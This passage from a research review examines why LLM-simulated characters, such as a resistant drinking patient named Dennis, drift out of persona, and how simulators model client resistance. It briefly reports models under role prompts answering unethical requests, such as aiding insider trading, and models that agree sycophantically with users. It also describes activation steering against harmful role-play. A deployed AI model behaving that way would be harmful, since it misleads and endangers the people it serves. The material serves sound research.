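The best test of this objection is an experiment from a few months earlier by members of the same group. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play students with ADHD for nine exchanges. The student either chatted freely with a model that played a friend or answered nine fixed questions. Three questions asked about a long lecture, group work and homework, and each was followed by "Can you help me understand that better?" and "What do you mean by that?"

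LLM judges again rated only the latest segment, this time on a 12-item index from 0 to 36. In free conversation, the score of the student with strong symptoms fell by 4.0 points between the first segment and the last. With the fixed questions, it fell by 0.1 points, 97% less. The score of the student with milder symptoms fell by 2.8 points in free conversation and 0.1 with the questions. Employees with ADHD who described a working day showed the same pattern.

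So after nine exchanges the models could still portray the character in full when asked about the right situations. This supports an alternative interpretation offered by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, that much of the measured decline occurred because the models had fewer occasions to show the character's traits, but it doesn't settle the matter. One of the fixed questions has the student imagine 20 to 30 minutes of a teacher's explanations and describe "your inner experience and your behavior", which is close to requesting a list of symptoms. The fixed condition also had no second model for the student to adapt to, so the conditions differed in more than topic.

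When a simulated patient stops showing a trait because the conversation gives it no occasion to, the effect on counselling practice can be as harmful as if the model had lost the character. A counsellor talking to Dennis has no script that returns to his symptoms every third question. A change of topic can explain why a character stops mentioning forgotten homework, but it hardly explains why Dennis would seem less guarded, since he can show guardedness in reply to almost any question. The ADHD studies did not measure a trait of that kind.

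### The same question after a longer conversation

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of changing topics by asking the same question every time and varying only the amount of conversation before it. They tested seven models and eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000.

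The researchers had each model hold conversations of more than 100 rounds (one question and one answer each) in character. They then cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from zero rounds to the full length, and asked the same test questions at each point. They reused the conversations because running a new long one for every test question would have been far too expensive. Since the persona and the questions stayed the same, any change in the answers must come from the conversation.

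Luz de Araujo and colleagues divide the conversations into two types. In persona-directed conversations, an interviewer asks about the character's childhood, job or favourite book. In goal-oriented conversations, a user asks for recipes, travel plans and other help, using requests that real people had sent to chatbots.

An LLM judge rated the replies within the conversations from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, style and avoidance of remarks about being an AI. All three ratings fell over the rounds, and they fell further in goal-oriented conversations. The models' answers to the fixed questions about the character's own story or expertise also got worse, compared with reference answers, as the preceding conversation got longer. This decline was about the same in both types of conversation.

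The fixed questions also included a personality interview, which the judge scored on the Big Five personality traits. As conversations grew longer, the scores moved away from those of the character. They also moved towards those of the same model without a persona, especially after goal-oriented conversations. The wording of the answers became less distinctive too. Software picked out combinations of words that distinguished a character's answers from the plain model's, such as "Magnificent" for the vain hunter Gaston and "As an AI" for the plain model. It found 41% fewer such combinations after the full conversation than at the start. The characters were becoming more like the default assistant, as Steenstra and colleagues feared would happen with simulated patients.

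Even the longest conversations, at between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, filled no more than about three quarters of the model's context window. Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones, but the loss was still significant in the largest.

A model's general quality score could rise even as it drifts out of a character such as Dennis. Models without a persona followed general instructions better than models playing characters did, but over persona-directed conversations the characters' answers to such instructions improved until they were about as good. The characters also became more likely to refuse harmful requests.

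A counselling session is closer to the interviews, since most of the questions are about the patient. It would be more like the goal-oriented type when the counsellor asks Dennis to list his reasons for drinking or plan his weekend. It is uncertain how well the results apply to him, because Lestat appears in the models' training data, while Dennis is defined only by a forty-word description. A hundred rounds is also much longer than a normal session, and the models date from 2025. The judge is another weak point. When one of the researchers checked 250 of its ratings, agreement was 0.65 (kappa) overall but only 0.44 for questions about a character's own story.

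### Describing a character and showing it

Researchers can also measure drift by asking the model about its character partway through the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026) did this with *SPASM*, a system that generates conversations between a client and a second model. They asked the client what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. They did so once before the conversation and again at set turns. The later questions went to a separate copy of the model with the same persona and the conversation up to that point, so the questions did not become part of the conversation.

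To compare the answers, Luo and Laban used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Drift at turn t is

Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer to the same question at turn t, and E turns an answer into its embedding. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, so drift ranges from 0 to 2. With lists of only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, which gives a drift of 0.2.

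Luo and Laban used the measure to test a change in how they presented the conversation to each model. They labelled every earlier line as the model's own or its partner's, instead of giving both models the same transcript with the same labels. Drift was lower with the new labels for all three models and all three questions, by 0.006 to 0.042, and eight of the nine differences were statistically significant. The size of these differences is hard to interpret, because the largest looks small on a scale that goes up to 2 but amounted to three quarters of a standard deviation.

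The new labels also ended a cruder failure that Luo and Laban call echoing, in which one speaker takes over the other's role, as when a client starts giving advice. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels.

The formula measures how far a character drifts but not in which direction, so the result could be the same whether Dennis's answers become more hostile or more docile. This measure is also a form of self-report.

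An earlier ADHD experiment shows how much drift a self-report can miss. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models talk about their working day for 18 turns with a neutral partner. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a questionnaire in character, and three LLM judges that had not been given the persona rated what it had said. The questionnaire and the judges both used the index from 0 to 36. For the character with strong symptoms, the self-report was 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while the observer rating fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 15.3 at turn 12 and 14.0 at turn 18.

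Adults with ADHD tend to report more symptoms than other people notice in them, so the gap of more than ten points between self-report and observer rating at turn 6 is not itself a sign of drift. Drift appears instead in the observer rating, which fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama 3.3 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while no model's self-report moved by more than 1.6 points on average.

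The two measures require different things from the model. A questionnaire item names a symptom, such as losing things, and the persona states whether the character has it, so the model can answer correctly from those two texts and ignore the conversation. In the conversation, nobody names the symptom. When the partner asks what happened after lunch, for example, the model has to mention the lost keys unprompted, in a way that also fits everything said before.

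The results for models without a persona support this reading and show that a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how it talks. These models rated themselves at about 15 on the questionnaire, nearly as high as the character with moderate symptoms, but the judges saw almost no symptoms in what they said (1.4 to 1.8 points).

Self-reports can still be usefully stable between conversations. When the researchers started the same character in 50 separate conversations, its scores varied little on both measures. But a character that starts out the same each time may still fade during every conversation.

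The fall in the observer rating has other possible explanations, including the changing topic and a dull conversation partner. The judges in *Stable Personas* rated all the turns so far rather than only the latest segment. Early symptoms therefore still counted in later ratings, so the later replies probably declined by more than 3.5 points, unless the judges treat longer texts differently. Agreement between the judges also fell, from an intraclass correlation of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists rated 20 texts on the same scale and agreed very closely with the judges (0.95), but the texts were single monologues, so this check does not cover the late turns where the decline appears.

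If self-description depends on the persona text in the input, it should fail when that text is missing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes such a case, discovered by accident. A personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to speak of Paul as somebody else. The software had put the persona in the system prompt only when it started a session, so later turns had the complete conversation history but not the persona text.

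Fraile Navarro recreated the fault. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, Paul never failed in 46 tests. Without it, 37 of 40 sessions failed after one or more automated status checks. Failures were no more common after 15 checks than after one, so the character changed suddenly rather than drifting. Some of the agents returned to normal conversation when the user contradicted them. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 such agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that still had the persona in the system prompt.

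Fraile Navarro distinguishes between a represented identity, which appears somewhere in the text, and an enacted one, which the model actually speaks from. Paul's conversation seemed normal although his self-description was wrong, while the students with ADHD kept describing themselves correctly as their ADHD behaviour faded. Testing a simulated patient only on how it describes itself, or only on how it behaves in conversation, can therefore miss one of these failures.

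## Why simulated characters drift

A character can fade even though its description normally stays in the system prompt, and so in the model's input, for the whole session. Researchers have offered several explanations: how the model weighs old text against new, the assistant character that developers train into it, its trained habit of agreeing, and the influence of the other speaker. More than one may be true.

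### A shrinking share of attention

Before a model produces a token, it combines information from all the earlier tokens through an operation called attention. The model represents each earlier token j as a list of numbers, vⱼ, and computes a score, sⱼ, for how relevant that token is at this point. The result is a weighted sum:

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The weights αⱼ add up to 1 and every new token gets a share, so a token can lose weight without becoming less relevant.

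Suppose Dennis's persona is 50 tokens long, and exp(s) is 4 for each persona token and 1 for each dialogue token. The persona contributes 50 × 4 = 200 to the total. After a first question of 20 tokens, its share of the attention is 200/220, or 91%. After twenty exchanges totaling 1,400 tokens, its share is 200/1,600, or 12.5%. Real models repeat this calculation in many units called attention heads, each of which computes its own scores.

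Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed this "attention decay" as a cause of drift. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one requiring French and one requiring joyful answers. To test a model at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question. A short program scored the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. Across 200 conversations, the models followed their own instructions less and less within eight rounds and began to follow their partner's.

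The researchers then measured how much attention the system prompt received in one attention head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, after the partner had spoken, whereas in Dennis's example it shrinks smoothly. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which a language model's own words stay close to the prompt in its internal representation while another speaker's words add new directions. If they are right, most of the loss comes from what the counsellor says, and a long speech by Dennis does his character little harm.

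Their remedy, split-softmax, directly increases the prompt's share of attention. It replaces the share π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total remains 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This takes no retraining, but it does require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually give. Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt during the conversation. When both methods reduced general knowledge by the same amount on a standard test, split-softmax kept the model following its instructions at least as well overall. It did better than repetition in the early rounds but worse in the later ones.

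Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together. The success of split-softmax adds some support for the idea that falling attention causes drift, but giving the persona more weight would probably also help if drift had another cause.

### The pull of the default assistant

Developers train language models to act as a helpful assistant, and a model without other instructions plays that character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the internal activity of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers used them as follows:

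1. They had the model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as lawyer, jester and ghost. Each role had five different system prompts, which made 1,200 answers per role.
2. An LLM judge sorted out the answers in which the model had not taken on the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers per role.
4. They did the same for the model's answers as itself, and subtracted the average of the roles from this list. The difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis.

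If each list had only two numbers, the assistant's average might be (5, 2) and the roles' average (1, 2). The axis is then (4, 0), so only the first number affects a reply's position on it. A reply at (5, 7) has the same position on the axis as the assistant's average, and a reply at (1, 7) has the same position as the roles' average.

Lu and colleagues also added the direction to the models' activations, or subtracted it, while the models were writing. When pushed away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, with a name and a birthplace. When a version of Gemma without assistant training was pushed towards the assistant end, it described itself less often as anxious, impatient or stubborn, which are traits a designer might well want in Dennis.

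In conversations of up to 15 turns between a model without a role and a simulated user, the model stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing. It moved away when the user talked about emotional problems or asked whether the AI was conscious. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on its previous position, although that message also depends on the earlier conversation.

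Their method for keeping a model in its assistant character, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v when the position is 3 and nothing when it is 6. Applying the formula to some of the middle and later layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious role, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

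Lu and colleagues wanted to stop models from leaving the assistant character, but a model playing the patient Dennis drifts back into it, and activation capping would speed up that drift. The formula can also set a maximum to keep the model away from the assistant character, but that is not enough to make it play Dennis. The characters at the far end of the axis include ghosts and bards, and models that the researchers pushed a long way in that direction often wrote mystical prose.

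In one of their conversations, the model did drift from its role back toward the assistant. A user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who arranges insider trades. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. At first it answered unethical requests every time, but after enough explanations it was within the assistant's normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the replies the researchers generated.

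The same mechanism could explain movement in both directions if each message makes a certain kind of speaker more likely. A confession of loneliness would make a confidant more likely, and a request for instructions would make an assistant more likely. Questions about Dennis's marriage should then keep him in character, while "What could you do in the evenings instead of drinking?" should bring out the assistant. But in the study by Leins and colleagues, the simulated students with ADHD drifted out of character while a friend asked about their day, without any request for instructions. To explain that, the model would also need a tendency to return to the assistant character whatever the other speaker says. Tracking a simulated patient's position on the axis through a whole session could show whether it has one.

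### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's trained tendency to agree with and please the person it is talking to. According to the review of earlier work in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), researchers generally trace it to training on human feedback. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, this training makes agreement more likely. But a model playing Dennis is supposed to reject suggestions and doubt that the counsellor can help.

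Dennis would be pleasant to talk to if he became sycophantic or if he turned into the assistant, but these are different changes. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a user became convinced that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness. As Qwen agreed more and more, it moved away from the assistant end of the axis. With activation capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously.

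To tell these explanations apart, a counsellor could tell Dennis that his wife is overreacting and that six beers a night is nothing to worry about. He should agree and become more stubborn about his drinking if the drift comes from sycophancy, but start to mention the health risks if the assistant character is taking over.

The evidence is thin. Leins and colleagues name sycophancy as a possible cause of drift and cite research in which longer conversations made models more agreeable. They also suggest, without testing it, that sycophancy may be why generic reminders did not help the student with milder symptoms. But sycophancy is a poor explanation for the decline they measured, because a student who admits to losing his homework is not disagreeing with anyone. It better explains why simulated therapy patients cooperate too readily, though a constant tendency to agree would make them too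 agreeable from the first line. The tendency would have to grow stronger during the session to produce drift.

### The influence of the other speaker

The other speaker can affect a character in ways other than asking for agreement. The most extreme is echoing, in which a model takes over its partner's role. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino et al., 2025), one model bought hotel rooms, cars or supplies from another. In one conversation, the customer began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the actual agent accepted. Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model, and began at turn 7.6 on average.

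Simulated customers echoed more often than simulated sellers, possibly because the training data contains more examples of the company's side. A model playing a patient might have a similar problem, since it also plays the person seeking help from a professional.

Better instructions and more reasoning did little to prevent echoing. Models that reasoned before answering still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% even when its prompt told it to represent only the customer's interests. Having the models state their role in a separate field of every reply, however, reduced echoing to 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested.

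In conversations between a doctor and a patient, most models did not echo at all. The researchers suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the roles distinct, though they did not test this by varying that authority. A counsellor who treats the client as an equal might offer less protection against echoing. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which echoed in 30% of the medical conversations but only 11.5% of the sales conversations.

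Some echoing may come from wrong labels. Software usually marks each line of a transcript as coming from the user or the assistant. When two models talk, these labels have to be reversed for one of them. Otherwise, the model playing Dennis may receive his own earlier lines under the counsellor's label. When Luo and Laban corrected the labels, the echoing stopped but the gradual drift was only reduced, so confusion about who said what can't explain all of the drift. Wrong labels are probably not the only cause of echoing either, because models in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments echoed even though each had its own version of the conversation history.

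A conversation partner can change how a model plays a character even if the two don't swap roles. Luo and Laban ran ten conversations with each persona and compared the embeddings of everything the client said. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the average distance between conversations with the same persona was 0.09. When DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced it as the client's partner, the distance rose to 0.34, meaning that GPT-4o-mini portrayed the same client much less consistently.

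To study where such influence leads, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and compared the embeddings of their replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings of both sides' replies ended up in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, a term for states that a process settles into from many starting points. The same thing happened when the models had no side to defend.

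When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and passed on habits such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

This could distort tests of AI therapists. If an easily influenced model plays Dennis, he may take on the manner of each therapist he talks to, so the therapists would not all face the same patient. But the debaters had positions to argue rather than personalities, so how far the finding applies to Dennis is uncertain.

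### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift does not keep growing but settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's predictions for the next token were from those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

The sum runs over all possible tokens y, where q(y) is the tested model's probability for the token and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. D is 0 if the two agree completely. They describe its course from one turn to the next as

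Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is a systematic change that depends on the current divergence, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, D keeps returning to an equilibrium.

They tested this on a rewriting task with increasingly contradictory instructions, and on models that played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. Reminding the customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's ratings from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

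The researchers estimated the equilibrium by fitting a line, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, which crosses zero at D = −a/b. They take a negative slope b as evidence of a force that pulls the model back, but pure noise around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1, because a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which would mean that every deviation from the equilibrium becomes 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction on the next turn, so the model would never settle. More likely, the rewriting task, at eight turns, was too short for a reliable estimate. The paper also describes a consistent downward shift with reminders, although the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

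The simulated students with ADHD were still losing symptoms after 28 turns. Leins and colleagues point out that the two studies measure different things, and that an airline's agent keeps bringing the customer's goal back into the conversation by asking about the booking. The friend in the ADHD study never restated the student's persona.

An equilibrium would also be compatible with any of the proposed causes. For example, if the model's default assistant persona is causing Dennis to drift, the drift will stop once he has become the assistant, but by then his original character will be gone.

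### Which observations separate the explanations

**Length or content.** Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded faster in goal-oriented conversations, even after accounting for the number of tokens. This fits the pull of the assistant better than attention decay, which would do equal damage in equally long conversations if it depended only on the amount of text. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' experiment, fixed questions almost eliminated the decline. Attention decay alone would not predict this either, but a change in topic or partner could explain it.

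In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated length from content more directly. They took real coding sessions, asked the model an unrelated question at various points, and compared its answer with one given after an equally long stretch of meaningless filler. For instance, one model said it had no favourite programming language after the filler but chose Python after the real session. In one long session, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 3. Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and did not grow. Its size is uncertain, since five LLM judges disagreed even on its average direction. A more refined version of attention decay could also fit these results, because meaningful text may draw more attention away from the prompt than filler does.

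**Dialogue that supports the character.** Dialogue can preserve a character as well as weaken it, because the model can infer who Dennis is from his own lines, as long as they are in character. His numerical example leaves this out and treats all dialogue as competing with the persona. Fraile Navarro removed the persona of the assistant Paul from the system prompt after a conversation with a person that contained many references to Paul. The agent still spoke as Paul on the next turn in all 20 sessions. When a single automated status check replaced that conversation, the agent failed to speak as Paul in all 10 sessions. When it stopped speaking as Paul, it usually identified itself as Claude, the model's default character, as one would expect from the pull of the assistant.

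When two models talk, their influence on each other may add to drift, but drift can happen without it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used questions written in advance, so no second model was adapting to the character, and the character still faded.

If characters drift because the model returns to its usual assistant persona, simulated patients should become calmer and healthier. But simulated patients with eating disorders developed more severe symptoms during a neutral conversation, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. Sycophancy does not explain that result well either. Attention decay predicts that the patient persona will lose influence but not what will replace it, so it is compatible with drift in either direction.

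Some findings fit nearly every explanation. Reminders of the persona slow drift, but they would do so whether the model had been attending less to the persona or something else had outweighed it. Leins and colleagues left out characters with few or no ADHD symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. Such characters may be stable because they are close to the default assistant, or because they have few symptoms to lose.

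## What resistance is and how models get it wrong

Resistance is when a patient, deliberately or not, holds back from or pushes against the therapist's work by saying little, changing the subject or objecting. *Addressing Client Resistance* (Watson, 2006) cites an older definition in which people avoid disclosing what an interviewer asks for because it makes them uncomfortable or anxious. Simulated patients get resistance wrong by either cooperating from the start or refusing everything to the end.

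### Forms of resistance

In 1989 Otani sorted resistant behaviour into four categories, which Watson illustrates:

- Quantity: the client says little, pauses often or stays silent. This is most common in people who did not choose to come, such as those sent by a court.
- Content: the client fills the time with small talk, abstract theories, questions about counselling methods or old mistakes. An outburst of anger or tears can have the same effect.
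- Style: the client discounts what the counsellor says, blames circumstances, forgets things, flatters, makes false promises or brings up something important in the last minute.
- Logistics: the client misses appointments, pays late or asks for personal favours.

A simulated patient usually exists for a single session, which leaves little room for missed appointments, and *PatientAct* uses only the first three categories.

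Flattery and false promises make resistance hard to recognise. If Dennis says, "You've given me a lot to think about, I'll cut right down," he may just want to go home. An over-cooperative model playing him could produce the same sentence, but everything it said afterwards would fit the promise. The difference would show when the counsellor asked which evening he would start, because the over-cooperative model would name one and a resistant patient might avoid answering.

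Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a patient's own reasons for change, divides resistance differently. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide, separates sustain talk (arguments for staying the same) from discord (friction with the counsellor). A patient who says "Beer's the only thing that gets me to sleep" is using sustain talk, while "You've been reading off that sheet since I sat down" shows discord. A counsellor who answers sustain talk by arguing for change may create discord, which often brings on more sustain talk.

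Ambivalence means wanting to change and not wanting to at the same time. An ambivalent Dennis might say, "I do feel better without it, but what else is there to do of an evening?" SAMHSA considers ambivalence normal and warns that counsellors who treat it as denial or resistance are likely to provoke discord. Rudeness is also different from resistance. Dennis could swear at the counsellor while explaining exactly how much he drinks, or be charming for an hour and reveal nothing.

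A model's refusal to answer isn't resistance. If a model playing a patient named Dennis says, "I'm not able to discuss harmful alcohol use," its safety training has made it drop the role. Software that only counts refusals would record this as resistance from the patient.

Real clients often resist at some point in a session, but not in most of what they say. In *RECAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on nearly 24,000 labelled client messages from Chinese text counselling, then used it to look for 13 kinds of resistance in 793 other sessions. It found resistance in more than 90% of sessions but in only about 17% of client messages. The average client showed more than two kinds per session. The model misses some subtle cases, and Dennis, whose wife sent him, may resist more than these clients did. Even so, it would be unusual for him to object to every remark.

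### Four tests

This literature suggests four tests of whether a simulated patient's resistance is authentic.

1. It responds to how the therapist behaves. If the counsellor opens with "Six beers a night is a serious problem," Dennis might answer, "Here we go. Did my wife write that for you?" If she asks what a normal evening looks like, he might say, "Get in, eat, couple of beers, telly." He is guarded both times, but only the lecture causes friction.
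2. It guards some topics and not others. Dennis will explain the warehouse's shift system at length. Asked about the argument with his wife, he says, "We had words. It's sorted."
3. It takes varied forms. He might play the problem down ("It's beer, not whisky"), blame someone else ("You'd drink too if you had my boss"), change the subject ("Is that your degree on the wall?") or just say "Dunno."
4. It can soften for a reason. When the counsellor remarks that he must be tired of being told off, he might say, "Every night, pretty much." A little later he adds, "I did miss my lad's match because of it. Once."

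The first test has the most support. Motivational interviewing treats resistance partly as a reaction to the counsellor's approach in the moment, and Watson lists poor rapport and badly chosen techniques among its causes. Mahrer, Murphy and colleagues take the deliberately extreme position that counsellors create resistance by making demands that the client then fails to meet. The second test rests on Watson's observation that resistance usually means a distressing issue has come up. If Dennis is as guarded about shift work as about his marriage, a student can't learn to find the topic that distresses him.

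The last test uses the word "can" because many real clients don't soften in one session. Like the first test, it requires more than one transcript, because a designer has to run the same Dennis with a kind counsellor and a dismissive one and compare the results.

An LLM may not judge resistance well. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4o recognised only 63% of the resistant messages in the *RECAP* data. General-purpose models had most trouble with clients who kept telling their own story as if the counsellor had not spoken. Trained human annotators agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.72), so trained people do share an idea of what resistance looks like.

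### Over-cooperation

An over-cooperative Dennis might answer the first question with "I think I've been using alcohol to cope with stress, and it's damaging my marriage." If the counsellor suggests that he drinks because he is lonely, he says he had never seen it that way. If she suggests that he is really angry with his father, he agrees with that too. By the fifth exchange he has planned three alcohol-free days a week and feels much better. A likely cause is that training has made the model tend to agree.

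Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Share Your Story?*, asked three counselling experts how the clients in 20 simulated sessions differed from real ones. GPT-4o-mini played both client and therapist. The largest share of the experts' comments, 36%, was about self-awareness. The simulated clients explained their feelings and habits clearly, whereas real clients are often confused or don't know where to start. Another 26% were about how readily the clients shared their experiences, 19% about their openness to any suggestion, and 11% about abrupt changes of emotion. So a model that was suitably reluctant to talk could still be unrealistic if it described its problems too clearly.

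Instructions to hold back had little effect. On a scale of 1 to 5, clients told to behave realistically scored 5.0 for openness, and those told to be closed still scored 4.28. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but they fit what the experts said.

Kim and colleagues therefore hid information from the model instead of asking it to keep secrets. Their system, MindVoyager, starts from a diagram of the client's situation, thoughts, feelings, deeper beliefs and memories. At first the model receives only some of the surface items and none of the deeper ones. Every few turns, another model judges whether the therapist has built rapport, and if so, the system unlocks one more surface item. It unlocks the deeper beliefs when a separate check finds that the therapist has helped the client explore their own mind. If the model playing Dennis hasn't yet been given the argument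 with his wife, it can't reveal that argument, though it may invent a different one.

The difficulty of such a client depends on the judge that controls the locks. GPT-4o as therapist unlocked the whole diagram in 45% of sessions on the hardest setting and 65% on the easiest. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 98% even on the hardest, either because it is an excellent therapist or because its responses suit the judge. Clients also did not always express the beliefs that had been unlocked. When a model tried to reconstruct the client's deeper beliefs and memories from the transcripts, on average only 13% to 22% matched the originals.

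### Choosing what the patient does before what he says

*Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that selects the kind of action the client will take before the model writes any words.

The client's profile includes background facts, a motivation that could lead to change, beliefs that stand in the way, plans the client would accept, and a receptivity level from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Suppose Dennis's motivation is fear of losing his driving licence, his belief is that everyone at work drinks as much as he does, and his receptivity is 2. After each remark by the counsellor, the simulator goes through four steps:

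1. It updates the client's state. Dennis starts in precontemplation, where he sees no need to change. He moves to contemplation only when the counsellor brings up his licence, to preparation once she has dealt with his belief about his colleagues, and to the end of the session after they have discussed a plan he would accept.
2. It chooses an action from a list for that state. In precontemplation Dennis can deny, downplay, blame, give information or engage politely. In contemplation he can also hesitate, doubt or acknowledge a reason to change, but no longer denies or blames. In preparation he can accept, reject or propose a plan.
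3. If the action needs facts, as blaming does, it picks a relevant piece of the profile.
4. The model writes the reply from the state, the action and any selected facts.

For the second step, the simulator averages two probabilities:

P(a) = ½ P₁(a | conversation) + ½ P₂(a | state, receptivity)

Here a is an action, P₁ is a language model's estimate of its probability after the conversation so far, and P₂ is how often clients with the same state and receptivity chose it in a set of counselling sessions. If the counsellor has been friendly, the model might give Dennis only a 10% chance of denying his problem. If clients like him denied it 40% of the time, the average is 25%. The simulator then draws an action at random, so Dennis doesn't always do the most likely thing, which helps with the test of variety.

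The sessions came from AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed YouTube demonstrations of motivational interviewing. Yang and colleagues call the data "real world", but acknowledge in an appendix that actors performed the sessions. They chose 86 clients from the videos that demonstrate good counselling and had GPT-4 label the clients' states, actions and receptivity. Two people who checked the labels found 80% to 87% of them correct. Because the counsellors in these videos are skilled, the data contain little about how clients react to a clumsy beginner, which is what a training simulator most needs to reproduce.

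The researchers compared their simulator with simpler prompts, using GPT-3.5 for the clients and the counsellor:

| Client | Average receptivity (1–5) | Motivated within 20 turns | Average turns until motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the problem only | 4.42 | 100% | 6.6 |
| Prompt with an example session | 4.08 | 100% | 7.6 |
| Prompt with the profile | 4.12 | 96% | 9.8 |
| Prompt with profile and list of actions | 3.86 | 94% | 9.9 |
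| Simulator of Yang and colleagues | 3.32 | 69% | 18.6 |
| Acted clients in AnnoMI | 3.27 | 48% | 27.6 |

With an ordinary prompt, nearly every client became motivated to change within 20 turns, compared with fewer than half of the acted clients. The simulator closed much of the gap, but its clients still became motivated too early. The problem remained when GPT-4o, a stronger model, replaced GPT-3.5. Within 20 turns, 90% of the clients with a profile prompt were motivated, compared with 61% with the simulator.

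The clearest result comes from a small test in which experts rated the receptivity of four clients, each simulated at three levels. With the simulator, the average ratings were 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3 for assigned levels of 1, 3 and 5. When the profile and list of actions were put in an ordinary prompt, the averages were 5.0, 4.3 and 5.0, so clients assigned the lowest receptivity looked fully cooperative. In another test, experts rated the realism of the simulator's clients at 3.16 out of 5, above 2.50 for the best ordinary prompt but far below 4.72 for the acted clients. The experts were co-authors of the paper.

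The simulator only partly passes the test of softening for a reason, because the only reason it requires is that the counsellor mention the patient's motivation, no matter how. A counsellor who snaps "You'll lose your licence, you idiot" has mentioned Dennis's motivation, while one who listens patiently but never mentions it gets nowhere. The insult may affect the language model's half of the action probabilities, but it isn't a factor in the rule for changing state.

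The change can also be sudden. In one sample conversation, a client calls his drinking normal and "not a big deal". The counsellor then links his tiredness to his fitness goals, the client's state changes, and in his next reply he is "definitely motivated to make some changes!" and thanks the counsellor for pointing it out. That sample comes from a variant in which clients can also relapse. In the standard version they only move forward, because the researchers saw no relapses in the AnnoMI sessions.

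### The same refusal for everyone

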